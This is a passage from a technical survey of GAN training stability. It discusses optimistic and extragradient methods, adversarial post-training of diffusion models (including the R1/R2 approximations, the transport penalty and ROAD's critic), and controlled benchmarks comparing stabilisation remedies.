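When $x=0$, the loss is at its lowest over the maximising player $y$ at the origin, and $y$ can raise it without limit for every value of $x$, so the origin isn't a minimax point either. The eigenvalues there are $\pm i\sqrt{15}$, so simultaneous steps spiral away from the origin. At $h=0.1$, optimistic steps converge to it and reduce the squared distance by about 18% per update.

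Extragradient converges to the same point, with a convergence factor of 0.87 per update. Consensus optimisation with small steps also makes that point stable. These methods damp rotation around any point where the gradient vanishes, whether or not that point is a solution.

*Properties of Fixed Points of Generalised Extra Gradient Methods* (Farzin, Pun and colleagues, 2025) proves a related inclusion for a family of extragradient methods with separate step sizes for the trial and real steps. With suitable step sizes, every saddle point is stable under these methods. The paper also corrects the 2018 definition of stability, which counts a point as stable even when the largest eigenvalue of the update has modulus exactly 1, where the linear test can't determine stability. The example above isn't affected, because its eigenvalues under optimistic steps all have modulus below 1.

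How often training ends at a bad point depends on the loss and where training starts. Daskalakis and Panageas also tested a random polynomial with ten parameters and a local solution at the origin. Optimistic steps reached that solution from 87% of 10,000 random starts and plain steps from 79.3%, even though the optimistic method has additional stable points.

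## Adversarial training that starts from a pretrained generator

Most convergence guarantees for GANs apply only to training that starts close to an equilibrium, and a generator with random weights starts far from one. Since 2025, the main large-scale use of adversarial losses has been to turn a diffusion model, which needs many steps to generate a sample, into a generator that needs only one. This training starts from a network that has already learned the data.

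A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, video or sound. Its training minimises a single squared error, so there is no opposing network and no saddle point. Generation is slow because the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 25 to 100 steps. Adversarial post-training trains the same network further against a discriminator, with the aim of producing a realistic sample in a single pass.

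### Why the diffusion model needs a warm-up

In flow matching, a common way to train diffusion models, the network sees a mixture $x_t=(1-t)x+tz$ of a real image $x$ and noise $z$, and predicts the difference $z-x$. Because the loss is a squared error, the best prediction is an average over all the images that could have produced the mixture. At $t=1$ the mixture is pure noise and carries no information about the image. The best prediction is then $z-\mathbb{E}[x|c]$, where $c$ is the text prompt, and removing it from the noise in one step gives

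$$z-\big(z-\mathbb{E}[x|c]\big)=\mathbb{E}[x|c]$$

An ideal diffusion model used in one step outputs the average of all images that fit the prompt. This output is the same for every noise vector, so the model is a generator in complete mode collapse. That may be why Lin and colleagues saw collapse when they started the adversarial training of their 2025 video GAN directly from the diffusion model.

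They avoided this by first applying consistency distillation, which trains a copy of the model to reach in one step the result that the original reaches in many. Each noise vector then has its own target. The distilled model's images were still very blurry, with an FID of 114.1 on prompts from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. Adversarial training lowered the FID to 22.1, close to the original model's 20.7 with 25 steps.

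In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) use the same three stages for music and sound effects. During a warm-up of 10,000 training steps, the model learns to jump from any point on a 15-step path to its end. They describe this as a smoother start than going straight to the adversarial loss. Generating from pure noise in one step was still difficult, so their models use a few steps and add fresh noise between them.

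A generator depends less on the warm-up when its input contains more than noise. In *SeedVR2*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-step model to restore low-quality video, a task in which the input already determines most of the output. Starting adversarial training directly from the many-step model caused no obvious mode collapse at first, but the resulting model was less effective on badly damaged video. They therefore first distilled the model from 64 steps to one, halving the number of steps in each of six rounds. In their ablation, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the original video, from 22.9 to 24.0 decibels.

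### What a good start leaves unsolved

Starting from a pretrained generator greatly reduces the amount of adversarial training needed. Lin and colleagues' generator produced sharp images after only 50 updates. But pretraining doesn't change the dynamics around the equilibrium, so the generator still needs damping. In the bilinear game, for example, simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the saddle point however close to it they start.

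The discriminator can also overpower a generator that starts well. Lin and colleagues started both networks from the diffusion model. Without a gradient penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to almost zero and the generator produced plain coloured panels.

The settings that worked covered a narrow range. On images, a learning rate of 0.000005 gave stable training, but rates five times lower and twice as high did not work well. On video, training suffered mode collapse with a batch size of 256 but not with 1,024. The discriminator's inherited weights also caused a problem with the noise level, which a diffusion network takes as an input. Setting it to zero for the discriminator's clean samples led to collapse, because the network learns nothing meaningful from pretraining at zero noise. Lin and colleagues instead gave the discriminator random noise levels and kept the samples clean.

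Some faults remained even when training was stable. In a user study, raters compared one-step samples with 25-step samples from the original diffusion model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the one-step sample minus the percentage in which they preferred the 25-step sample.

| | Visual fidelity | Correct structure |
|---|---|---|
| Images | +37.2 | −13.1 |
| Video | +10.4 | −38.5 |

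The one-step samples had better detail and more realistic colours, but more malformed objects and bodies. Lin and colleagues suspect that one pass through the network gives the generator too little capacity. When they gradually changed the noise to turn one image into another, structural errors often appeared along the way. *Adversarial Flow Models* supports this explanation with one-step generators that reuse their layers. FID on ImageNet improved from 2.38 with 28 layers to 2.08 with 56 and 1.94 with 112, although the number of parameters barely changed.

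### Approximated R1 and R2

The R1 penalty can restrain an overpowering discriminator, but its exact form needs a second derivative. In 2025, several standard tools for training large Transformers didn't support this, including FlashAttention and PyTorch's system for splitting a model across processors. Lin and colleagues replaced the derivative with a comparison between a real sample and a slightly noisy copy:

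$$\mathcal{L}_{aR1}=\big(D(x)-D(x+\epsilon n)\big)^2$$

Here $n$ is standard normal noise and $\epsilon$ is small. To first order, the difference between the two scores is $\epsilon\,n\cdot\nabla_xD(x)$. The square of this difference, averaged over the noise, is $\epsilon^2\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2$, so the term penalises the same quantity as R1, scaled by $\epsilon^2$. *Adversarial Flow Models* divides the term by $\epsilon^2$ to remove this factor.

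The approximation needs one extra forward pass and no second derivative, but it is noisy. With a single draw of $n$, the estimate for one image equals the true squared gradient times a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.4. Averaging over a large batch reduces this noise.

Approximated R1 stopped the rapid collapse, but when Wang and colleagues used the same method for video restoration, performance still deteriorated after long training, for example 20,000 iterations. Following R3GAN, they switched to the relativistic loss and penalised the discriminator's gradient on generated samples as well as real ones. The penalty on generated samples, approximated R2, uses the same formula as approximated R1, with a generated sample in place of $x$.

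The table gives their ablation after 20,000 iterations. LPIPS and DISTS measure the perceptual difference between the restored and original video, so lower is better.

| Training losses | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating, R1 | 0.310 | 0.136 |
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 0.278 | 0.109 |
| plus pixel loss | 0.251 | 0.099 |
| plus feature loss | 0.244 | 0.092 |

Wang and colleagues also report that mode collapse eventually occurred in the first version but not in the second. They changed the loss and added R2 together, so the ablation doesn't show which change prevented the collapse. The pixel and feature losses give the generator a definite target because they compare its output with the original video. At high weights they made the results slightly too smooth, and the final model uses them at a tenth of the strength.

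### Giving the generator one map to learn

When a generator produces samples from noise, there is no reference output to compare each sample with. The adversarial loss requires only that the samples as a whole match the data, and doesn't determine which noise vector should produce which sample. For example, if the noise and the data are both standard normal, no discriminator can distinguish $G(z)=z$ from $G(z)=-z$. Distillation gives the generator a particular map from noise to samples as a starting point, but the adversarial loss doesn't preserve that map.

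*Adversarial Flow Models* identifies this freedom as a major cause of instability, because the generator keeps drifting from one map towards another. It adds a cost on the distance between each noise vector and its output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ot}}=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\frac1n\|G(z)-z\|^2\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions, which must be the same for noise and data. In the example, the cost is 0 for $G(z)=z$ and 4 for $G(z)=-z$. In general, a result called Brenier's theorem guarantees that exactly one map turns normally distributed noise into the data at the lowest average squared distance.

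The models in *Adversarial Flow Models* start from random weights, which makes them a hard test of the transport penalty. The generator and discriminator are both standard Transformers, trained with the relativistic loss and approximated R1 and R2 gradient penalties. Without the transport penalty, training on ImageNet diverged at all three gradient penalty strengths, with FIDs of 172 to 178 after 20 epochs. Adding the transport penalty lowered the FID at 20 epochs to 54 in the best setting.

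The penalty competes with the adversarial loss, since its own minimum is a generator that returns the noise unchanged. The Dirac-GAN shows both effects. Let the data be at 0, let the noise be a single point at 1, and use the Wasserstein loss with an R1 penalty of strength $\gamma$ and a transport penalty of weight $\lambda$. The players then move according to

$$\dot\theta=-\psi-2\lambda(\theta-1),\qquad\dot\psi=\theta-\gamma\psi$$

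The term $-2\lambda\theta$ is friction on the generator, so training converges even if $\gamma=0$. But with both penalties, the generator comes to rest at

$$\theta=\frac{2\lambda\gamma}{1+2\lambda\gamma}$$

instead of 0. For $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, this is 29% of the way from the data to the noise. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 cuts the error to 2%.

The training schedule in *Adversarial Flow Models* works the same way. The weight starts at 0.2, which determines the choice of map while the networks are still far from the data, and is then lowered. After 100 passes, FID was 29.4 with a constant weight, 8.51 when the weight fell to 0.01, and 8.69 when it fell to zero. The method also rescales the discriminator's gradient to a standard size so that one weight suits models of different sizes. Without rescaling, the gradient varies with the network and the strength of its penalties.

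The vanishing-gradient problem remained even with the transport penalty, and optimistic steps and unequal learning rates were ineffective in these experiments. Two restarts helped near the end of training. Once the averaged generator stopped improving, the training procedure copied the averaged weights into the active generator after every pass. When progress stalled again, it replaced the discriminator with an earlier copy. For the smallest model, FID fell from 7.30 to 7.05 after the first change and to 6.07 after the second, though the learning rate also fell each time.

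### The continuous-time version

The same method can train a generator to move samples between any two noise levels, which allows generation in several steps. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* that training becomes less stable as the gap between the two levels shrinks, and that the objective breaks down when the gap is zero. The generator's input is then already a correct sample, so returning it unchanged would satisfy any discriminator.

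Their solution compares directions of movement instead of samples. A diffusion model predicts a velocity $v$ at each noisy image $x_t$, and the discriminator scores it by how fast its own output changes along that velocity:

$$\nabla_xD(x_t,t)\cdot v+\frac{\partial D(x_t,t)}{\partial t}$$

Training the discriminator pushes this score towards 1 for velocities computed from real images and towards −1 for the generator's predictions. At equilibrium, $D$ is flat everywhere.

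Lin, Yang and colleagues applied this loss to SiT, a pretrained diffusion model for ImageNet, for ten passes through the data. They needed neither a gradient penalty nor the transport penalty, but they froze the generator for the first two passes while the discriminator adapted, then trained the discriminator for 16 steps per generator step. Without guidance, a common technique for strengthening the effect of the class label, FID improved from 8.26 to 3.63. Ten more passes with the original squared error instead gave 8.64, so the gain came from the adversarial loss.

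The improved model still uses 250 steps, so generation is no faster. But the result does show how much a good starting point can matter. A smaller model trained from scratch with the same loss needed the transport penalty and improved more slowly than with ordinary flow matching.

### A Transformer critic with a limited slope

In *ROAD* (October 2026), Li, You and Huang looked to the critic for the cause of instability. Their method turns the image generator SDXL into a one-step generator with a single adversarial loss. Training starts directly from SDXL's weights, with no distillation stage, so a warm-up isn't always necessary.

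ROAD's critic uses DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stay frozen, to extract a feature vector for each patch of an image. The critic takes these features from four depths of the encoder, mixes them with random weights, and passes them to small trainable networks called heads. The heads score every patch separately at each depth, and the adversarial loss applies to each score.

The table compares different heads with the same generator. FID here uses 10,000 COCO prompts.

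| Critic head | Parameters (millions) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 24.8 | 19.02 |
| Deeper convolutional | 54.8 | 21.52 |
| Plain Transformer | 54.4 | collapsed |
| ViTGAN, an earlier Transformer design | 54.3 | 15.40 |
| ROAD's Transformer | 54.3 | 14.54 |

In a Transformer, image patches exchange information through attention. Each patch has a query vector and a key vector, and the product of one patch's query with another's key determines how much information the first takes from the second. If both vectors double in length, the product quadruples, and a small change in the image can switch a patch's attention from one patch to another. The slope of ordinary attention therefore has no upper limit, even if every weight matrix satisfies a Lipschitz constraint.

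Li and colleagues limit the slope in three ways. They apply spectral normalisation to every trained weight matrix. They compute attention from the angle between query and key, and cap the factor that multiplies the result. They also scale down what each block adds to its input, initially dividing it by the number of blocks. If each of four blocks could add a change as large as the change in its input, the original change could grow 16-fold. Dividing each addition by four limits that growth to about 2.4-fold.

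These controls provably bound the slope as long as no query or key gets too close to zero, but the design doesn't guarantee that. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that slope control can determine whether a critic of this size trains or collapses. Because they tested the three controls only together, it doesn't show which of them prevented the collapse.

### Redrawing the random mixing

With the new head, training improved quickly, then began to oscillate and slowly got worse. The discriminator appeared to have memorised its training images. The standard remedy is data augmentation, which randomly changes the images the discriminator sees. Two established forms of augmentation lowered the best FID only slightly, from 14.54 to 14.46 and 14.38, and did not stop the decline.

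Li and colleagues traced the problem to the random mixing of features. Projected GANs introduced this mixing, with random weights that are drawn once and then fixed, to stop the critic from relying on a few dominant features. But random mixing amplifies some directions in feature space and weakens others. In a simplified model, the generator's error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of that direction's amplification. Error along a direction amplified a tenth as much as another therefore takes 100 times as long to correct.

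Two measurements support this account. Replacing the mixing in a trained critic with a fresh random one reduced the average gap between its scores for real and generated images from about 5 to about 0, so the critic had adapted to one particular mixing. Simple linear classifiers trained to separate real from generated images also did worse on features from the original mixing than on features from a fresh one, which suggests that the remaining errors lay where the original mixing made them hard to detect.

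ROAD therefore draws a new mixing every 5,000 steps and keeps everything else, including the weights of the generator and the heads. At each redraw, the critic loses its ability to separate the two kinds of image and then regains it. FID fell from 14.54 to 12.08 and was steadier late in training. Intervals of 2,000 and 10,000 steps gave similar best scores.

The measurements show that the critic adapts to its mixing, but they don't prove that this adaptation causes the decline. Each redraw also temporarily weakens the critic, as reloading an old discriminator did in *Adversarial Flow Models*, and this weakening alone might help a generator that has fallen behind.

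### A penalty on every output

The last change concerns the gradient penalty. R1 applies to a single score, and ROAD's critic has many. The usual solution is to average the $n$ scores first and penalise the gradient of the average. Li and colleagues call this pooled R1. If $g_i$ is the gradient of score $i$ with respect to the image, pooled R1 and their own *Jacobian R1* penalise

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|^2$$

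If two scores have gradients $g$ and $-g$, their average has zero gradient, so pooled R1 is zero however steep the scores are, while Jacobian R1 is $\|g\|^2$. The adversarial loss acts on each score separately, so steep individual scores still affect the generator even when pooled R1 is zero.

Computing every $g_i$ takes a separate backward pass for each score. ROAD instead gives each score a random sign, adds the signed scores and computes the gradient of the sum. In the example, matching signs give a gradient of 0 and opposite signs give $2g$ or $-2g$. The average squared length is $2\|g\|^2$, and dividing by the number of scores gives exactly $\|g\|^2$. One random draw per image is enough in practice.

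The table separates the effects of the new mixing schedule and the new penalty.

| Random mixing | Penalty | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Pooled R1 | 14.54 |
| Fixed | Jacobian R1 | 13.62 |
| Redrawn | Pooled R1 | 12.08 |
| Redrawn | Jacobian R1 | 11.03 |

Redrawing the mixing lowers FID by about 2.5 with either penalty, and Jacobian R1 lowers it by about 1 with either schedule, so the two changes seem to address different problems. Each score is the best from a run's checkpoints, taken 500 steps apart. Using the best score favours runs that oscillate, because it ignores their worse checkpoints, so the table probably understates the benefit of redrawing in a long run.

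When the mixing was redrawn, Lin and colleagues' approximated R1 reached only 14.49, worse than either exact penalty. Noise in its estimate may be one reason, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. The exact penalty seems worth the extra computation when the critic is small enough to allow second derivatives.

### How good the SDXL result is

ROAD scored an FID of 11.03, compared with 19.29 for SDXL using its usual many-step sampling. The best competing one-step version of SDXL, SiDa, scored 15.23. DMD2, a widely used method that adds a second large network to track the generator's output, scored 19.01. In Li and colleagues' own runs, ROAD matched the best FID of a DMD2 variant with a distillation warm-up in about a ninth of the computing time.

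The FID comparison with SDXL overstates the improvement in image quality. Lin and colleagues found that FID can misrank one-step models. The one-step version of FLUX, another image generator, had a better FID than the 25-step version (18.8 against 26.3), although raters clearly preferred the 25-step images. On PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, ROAD scored 22.13 and SDXL 22.11, so ROAD's one-step images are probably about as appealing as SDXL's. On a second generator, SD3.5-M, ROAD again had a better FID than the original model (13.73 against 18.01) but a lower PickScore (22.00 against 22.38).

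ROAD is also still sensitive to the balance between generator and critic. With pooled R1 and redrawn mixing, its FID was 15.14 with the small version of DINOv3, 12.08 with the medium version and 16.33 with the large version. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result with the large version, the strongest encoder, to an imbalance between the two networks, which redrawing the mixing reduces but doesn't remove.

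## How the remedies compare under equal conditions

Most experiments on a remedy so far come from the researchers who proposed it, and each group chose its own networks, data and amount of tuning. Independent comparisons are rarer, and two of the largest date from 2017 and 2018. They mainly measured how good the best runs were, so we can learn little from them about how often training fails.

### What a fair test needs

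In a fair test of reliability, every method gets the same networks, data and number of tuning attempts. Researchers decide in advance what counts as a failed run, test each setting from many random starts, and report the share of failed runs alongside the best score.

Suppose 80% of method A's runs collapse and end with an FID of 150, while the rest score between 8 and 12. Method B never collapses and scores between 10 and 14.

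| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapse | 80% | none |
| Median FID | 150 | 12 |
| Average best FID in 20 runs | 8.9 | 10.2 |

On average, about four of A's 20 runs succeed, and all 20 collapse only 1% of the time (the table does not account for that case). A paper that reported only the best score would therefore recommend A, even though A usually fails.

An average can also hide failed runs. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* reports an FID of 102 ± 184 for relativistic GANs on handwritten digits, which could come from four good runs at about 13 and one failed run at about 460.

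Five seeds are also too few to show that a method is safe. If none of five runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 14% with 20 clean runs and 6% with 50.

Whether a training run counts as a failure depends on the criterion used. In the 200-architecture trial of WGAN-GP, raising the required inception score from 3 to 5 cut the standard GAN's successes from 111 to 42. *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI* (2026) reports that generators trained on 5% of the training data produced blurry, nearly identical scans (similarity of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means identical). Yet the accuracy of a classifier that used these scans varied by at most 0.023 across three generator seeds, so training was stable by that measure even though the generators had collapsed.

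### Seven losses with equal tuning

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GAN losses on four datasets. They used the same architecture for every loss except one, whose discriminator has to be an autoencoder. For each loss on each dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of learning rate, Adam's momentum, number of discriminator steps, batch normalisation and the strength of any clipping or penalty. They then retrained the best combination from 50 random starts. Reproducing the experiments would take nearly seven years on a single graphics processor.

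The table gives the mean FID and standard deviation for five of the losses.

| Loss | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least squares | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
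| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

The ranking depends on the data. WGAN-GP was the best of the seven on faces and the worst on digits. Lucic and colleagues concluded that no loss consistently beat the 2014 non-saturating loss, and that a larger tuning budget could matter more than a better algorithm.

The clipped WGAN is a partial exception to that conclusion. Its mean FID is lower than the non-saturating GAN's on all four datasets (though barely so on digits), which is surprising for a method with so many known defects. But those results came after a long search over settings. At the recommended settings with Adam, its FID was 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on faces. When Lucic and colleagues chose narrower ranges of settings on the clothing data and reused them on other datasets, the ranges worked well for the non-saturating GAN but less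 well for the clipped WGAN. Someone with a new dataset and little time for tuning would probably notice this sensitivity before any improvement in FID.

The study only partly measures reliability. Fifty seeds would be enough for a useful estimate of failure rates, but the means in the table exclude outliers, which were usually severe mode collapses or failed runs. The paper notes such runs for the least-squares GAN on digits and faces, and mentions failure rates of up to 20%, but it doesn't tabulate a rate for each loss. Each score also comes from the best snapshot of its run, so a run that collapsed late could still score well.

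### Penalties and normalisation with equal tuning

A year later, much the same team studied regularisation in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018). They fixed the non-saturating loss and a residual network, and varied only how the discriminator was regularised or normalised, with methods including batch normalisation, layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, WGAN-GP's gradient penalty and a penalty on large weights. They trained on photographs of faces and bedrooms, using 24 hyperparameter settings from earlier papers and 240 more from an automated search. For the first 24, they took the median over five random seeds.

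Batch normalisation in the discriminator made the results worse. The gradient penalty could improve the images but didn't stabilise training, and its strength was hard to balance against the loss. Spectral normalisation improved quality more consistently and took less computation. The clearest difference was in how many settings had to be tried. In one comparison, the gradient penalty needed at least six to reach an FID below 100, while spectral normalisation reached a better score with two. Kurach and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation for a new dataset and a small budget.

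They also wrote that "none fully address the stability issues". Their plots include only the best 5% of models, roughly 13 of 264 settings, so the plots can't show how large the remaining problem was. The study treats a narrow spread among these models as a sign of stability. Method A in the example above would pass that test easily, since its best 5% contains no collapsed runs. The number of attempts needed to reach a given score is a better measure of stability, because failed attempts count against a method.

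Kurach and colleagues describe several obstacles to comparing results across papers. FID can vary by more than 10% depending on how it is computed. Published code often differs from the published algorithm. Even with the same starting weights and data order, two runs can end with different scores because some operations on graphics processors are random. Avoiding them can make training about ten times slower.

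The study didn't cover R1 or R2, the penalties with the strongest convergence theory. It also didn't settle whether remedies should be combined. Adding spectral or layer normalisation to a gradient penalty gave much better top scores than no remedy, but Kurach and colleagues judged the gains from combining methods marginal given the tuning required. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* warns that combining strong spectral normalisation with a large gradient penalty can restrain the critic too much, and favours relying mainly on one of them.

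*StudioGAN* (2022) made broad comparisons easier by putting seven architectures, four losses and twelve regularisation modules into one library. In its tests, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and was harder to train on data whose classes differ greatly.

### R1 and R2 on two-dimensional data

In 2018, Mescheder and colleagues tested R1 and R2 against other methods on problems small enough to measure convergence directly. They trained five methods (no penalty, R1, R2, and WGAN-GP with one or five critic steps) on four two-dimensional datasets with six architectures. After 50,000 iterations, they estimated the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real data.

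R1 and R2 did about equally well, but only slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty, even though R1 and R2 have a convergence proof and the other two provably fail on the Dirac-GAN. The slight lead is uncertain because the tuning wasn't equal. Every method was tried with two optimisers and four learning rates, but those with a penalty were also tried with three penalty strengths, which gave them 24 settings to choose from, compared with eight for unpenalised training. In the invented example, going from eight tries to 24 lowers method B's average best FID from 10.4 to 10.2 with no change in the method.

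The test kept only the best setting for each combination of method, data and architecture, so it can't show how often poor settings ruin training. The test may also have been too easy, since unpenalised GANs in the same paper quickly collapsed on large image datasets.

The clearest evidence from direct counts of failure still comes from two 2017 tests, the 200-architecture trial and the 25 DCGAN runs in which the prediction step cut collapses from 20 to one. The people who ran each test had also proposed the method that won it.

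### R3GAN in other hands

In its developers' test on stacked digits, R3GAN needed both R1 and R2 to train. Two other groups have since tried R3GAN on very different data, with mixed results.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, trained R3GAN on about 3,600 microscope images of human embryos. They began with the settings for FFHQ-256, the closest of the original datasets, and shortened the schedule to suit the small dataset, but the FID stalled at around 259. R3GAN has a burn-in phase, during which it gradually moves the learning rate, penalty strength and other settings from their starting values to their final ones. Lengthening that phase helped, as did making the penalty grow stronger during training instead of weaker.

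| Penalty schedule | Best FID |
|---|---|
| 150 falling to 15, short burn-in | about 259 |
| 150 falling to 15, burn-in longer than the run | 70 |
| 15 rising to 150 | 60 |
| 7 rising to 75 | 57 |
| 5 rising to 40 | 36 |

Pan and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting. They argue that with few images, the discriminator memorises its training set and so needs more restraint late in training. This is reasonable, but the last row also comes from a longer run, of 750,000 images compared with 300,000 at the start. The paper reports repeat runs with new seeds for only one of its comparisons, leaves out some intermediate trials and tests no other GAN. It does show that a local convergence proof doesn't supply working settings, since the same loss and penalties gave unusable images or fairly good ones depending on the schedule.

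*When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (He, 2026) reports that R3GAN trained without trouble but was of little use for filling gaps in time series such as weather records. A simple method filled each gap first, and the GAN then corrected the result. The GAN cut the error by 48% to 70% when the first guess was zero or the series average, but raised it by an average of 0.7% over eight runs when the first guess was a straight line between the neighbouring values. On the weather data, the GAN had an error of 0.228 when it started from zeros, compared with 0.067 for straight lines alone and 0.039 for an older recurrent network.

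He reports these as 14 single runs with differing settings, and says that the average excludes a ninth straight-line run with faulty logs, in which the error rose by 21.9%. Stable training didn't make the GAN competitive at this task, but the study can't show whether the adversarial loss did harm or had no effect, because no run trained the same network without the discriminator.

### When remedies interact

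Testing remedies one at a time shows how they will work together only if their effects add up. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) reports a counterexample from a GAN that trains an embedding network against its generator to produce faces. It compares four models, with and without R1 and with and without L2 normalisation, which prevents the embedding network from exploiting the size of its outputs. With neither, the images collapsed into colourful tiles. Normalisation alone made the collapse worse, because the embedding network exploited high-contrast regions instead. R1 alone gave sharper faces but introduced a new instability. Only the model with both avoided these failures. The result is only suggestive, because there was one model of each kind, but anyone who had tested normalisation alone would have rejected it, even though it was part of the combination that worked.

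Practitioners often combine remedies without separating their effects. *Generating Heterogeneous 3D Geological Microstructures from 2D Images* (2026) uses spectral normalisation, an R1 penalty on every sixteenth step and gradient clipping for the generator. It also gives the generator a higher learning rate than the discriminator, although the theory of local minimax points favours a faster discriminator.

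A stable training setup can also hide differences between methods. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) compares three methods on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. Without augmentation, training was prone to collapse, and the proposed penalty clearly improved the variety of generated images. With augmentation, training was already stable, and all three methods had nearly the same training curves, averaged over three seeds.

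### A test outside image generation

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses adversarial training to build simulators for robots. A learned simulator predicts how a robot's state changes after each action. Software that learns to control the robot inside the simulator tends to exploit the simulator's errors, so a critic identifies the states where predicted and real transitions differ most. The training procedure then collects more real data from those states.

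The comparison covers three ways of training on a simulated one-legged hopper, with five random seeds each. The table gives the prediction error in the regions where the hopper's motion is hardest to predict.

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Adversarial, example weights capped at 3 | 0.077 ± 0.006 |
| Adversarial, example weights up to 10 | 0.119 ± 0.016 |
| Ordinary prediction loss | 0.140 ± 0.006 |

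The cap limits how much any one training example can count, unlike the weight clipping of a Wasserstein GAN, which acts on the network's parameters. It lowered the error by a third and reduced the variation between seeds. The comparison with ordinary training is less fair, because the ordinarily trained model saw only the initial data, which under-represented the difficult regions. All the runs converged smoothly, so the experiment measures accuracy and consistency, not protection from collapse.

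Dann and colleagues also offer a proof of stability, but it covers averaged strategies in a convex-concave game. They take it to rule out cycling, but it does so only for the averages. In the bilinear game, for example, the average can converge while the players keep circling. The proof also assumes convexity, and a neural simulator's loss isn't convex in the network's weights. The five smooth runs are better evidence of stability, though they cover only five seeds.

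### The remedies side by side

No single score can rank all these methods, because they have different aims. *A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) divides methods into those that act on the training dynamics, those that help the generator fit the data distribution, and those that improve the discriminator as a classifier. The table lists what each remedy changes, its main theoretical result, its most informative test and its overhead. Few of the tests count how often training fails across many random seeds.

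| Remedy | What it changes | Theory and main assumption | Best test of reliability | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Which snapshot to keep | No convergence guarantee | BigGAN gave good snapshots before collapsing near step 165,000, averaged over eight starts | 10,000 to 50,000 images per score |
| Weight averaging | The generator that makes the samples | Shrinks a circling orbit; can't rescue a diverging run | Better FID on CIFAR-10; no collapse count | A second copy of the generator |
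| Weight clipping | The critic's weights | No convergence on the Dirac-GAN with a fixed number of critic steps | Good scores over 50 seeds in Lucic and colleagues, after a long search and without outliers | Very little, but often five critic steps |
| WGAN-GP | The critic's loss | No convergence on the Dirac-GAN with a fixed number of critic steps | 189 of 200 architectures, against 42 for a standard GAN; the set favoured it | Second derivatives, often five critic steps |
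| R1 and R2 | The discriminator's loss | Local convergence if the generator can match the data exactly | Stacked digits, where training needed both | Second derivatives, or a noisy approximation |
| Spectral normalisation | The discriminator's weight matrices | Limits the slope; no convergence on the Dirac-GAN | Fewest attempts for a good score in Kurach and colleagues | 10–20% more time than weight normalisation |
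| Prediction | One player's update | Converges on bilinear games if steps are small enough | 1 collapse in 25 runs, against 20 without it | About 9% more time |
| Unrolling | The generator's gradient | Damps the bilinear game | 14 collapses in the same 25 settings, with a simplified version | About four times the time for five steps |
| Extragradient | Both players' updates | Converges on smooth convex-concave losses with exact gradients | Every run collapsed on two deep GANs; none did with variance reduction | Twice the gradients; more with variance reduction |
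| Optimistic steps | Both players' updates | Converges on bilinear games if steps are small enough | Better scores over five seeds with a gradient penalty; no collapse count | One stored gradient |
| Consensus optimisation | Both players' updates | Damps rotation near a saddle point; can also attract training to bad points | Steadier losses on a small GAN | Second derivatives |
| Unequal learning rates | The players' relative speed | Stabilises strict local minimax points above some ratio; no help on the bilinear game | No collapse count | One more setting to tune |
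| Negative step sizes | The sign and size of the steps | Converges on bilinear games | Bilinear games only | None per step |
| Pretrained generator | The starting point | No guarantee by itself | No collapse count; a large video GAN still needed a warm-up and a penalty | A trained diffusion model, often with distillation |
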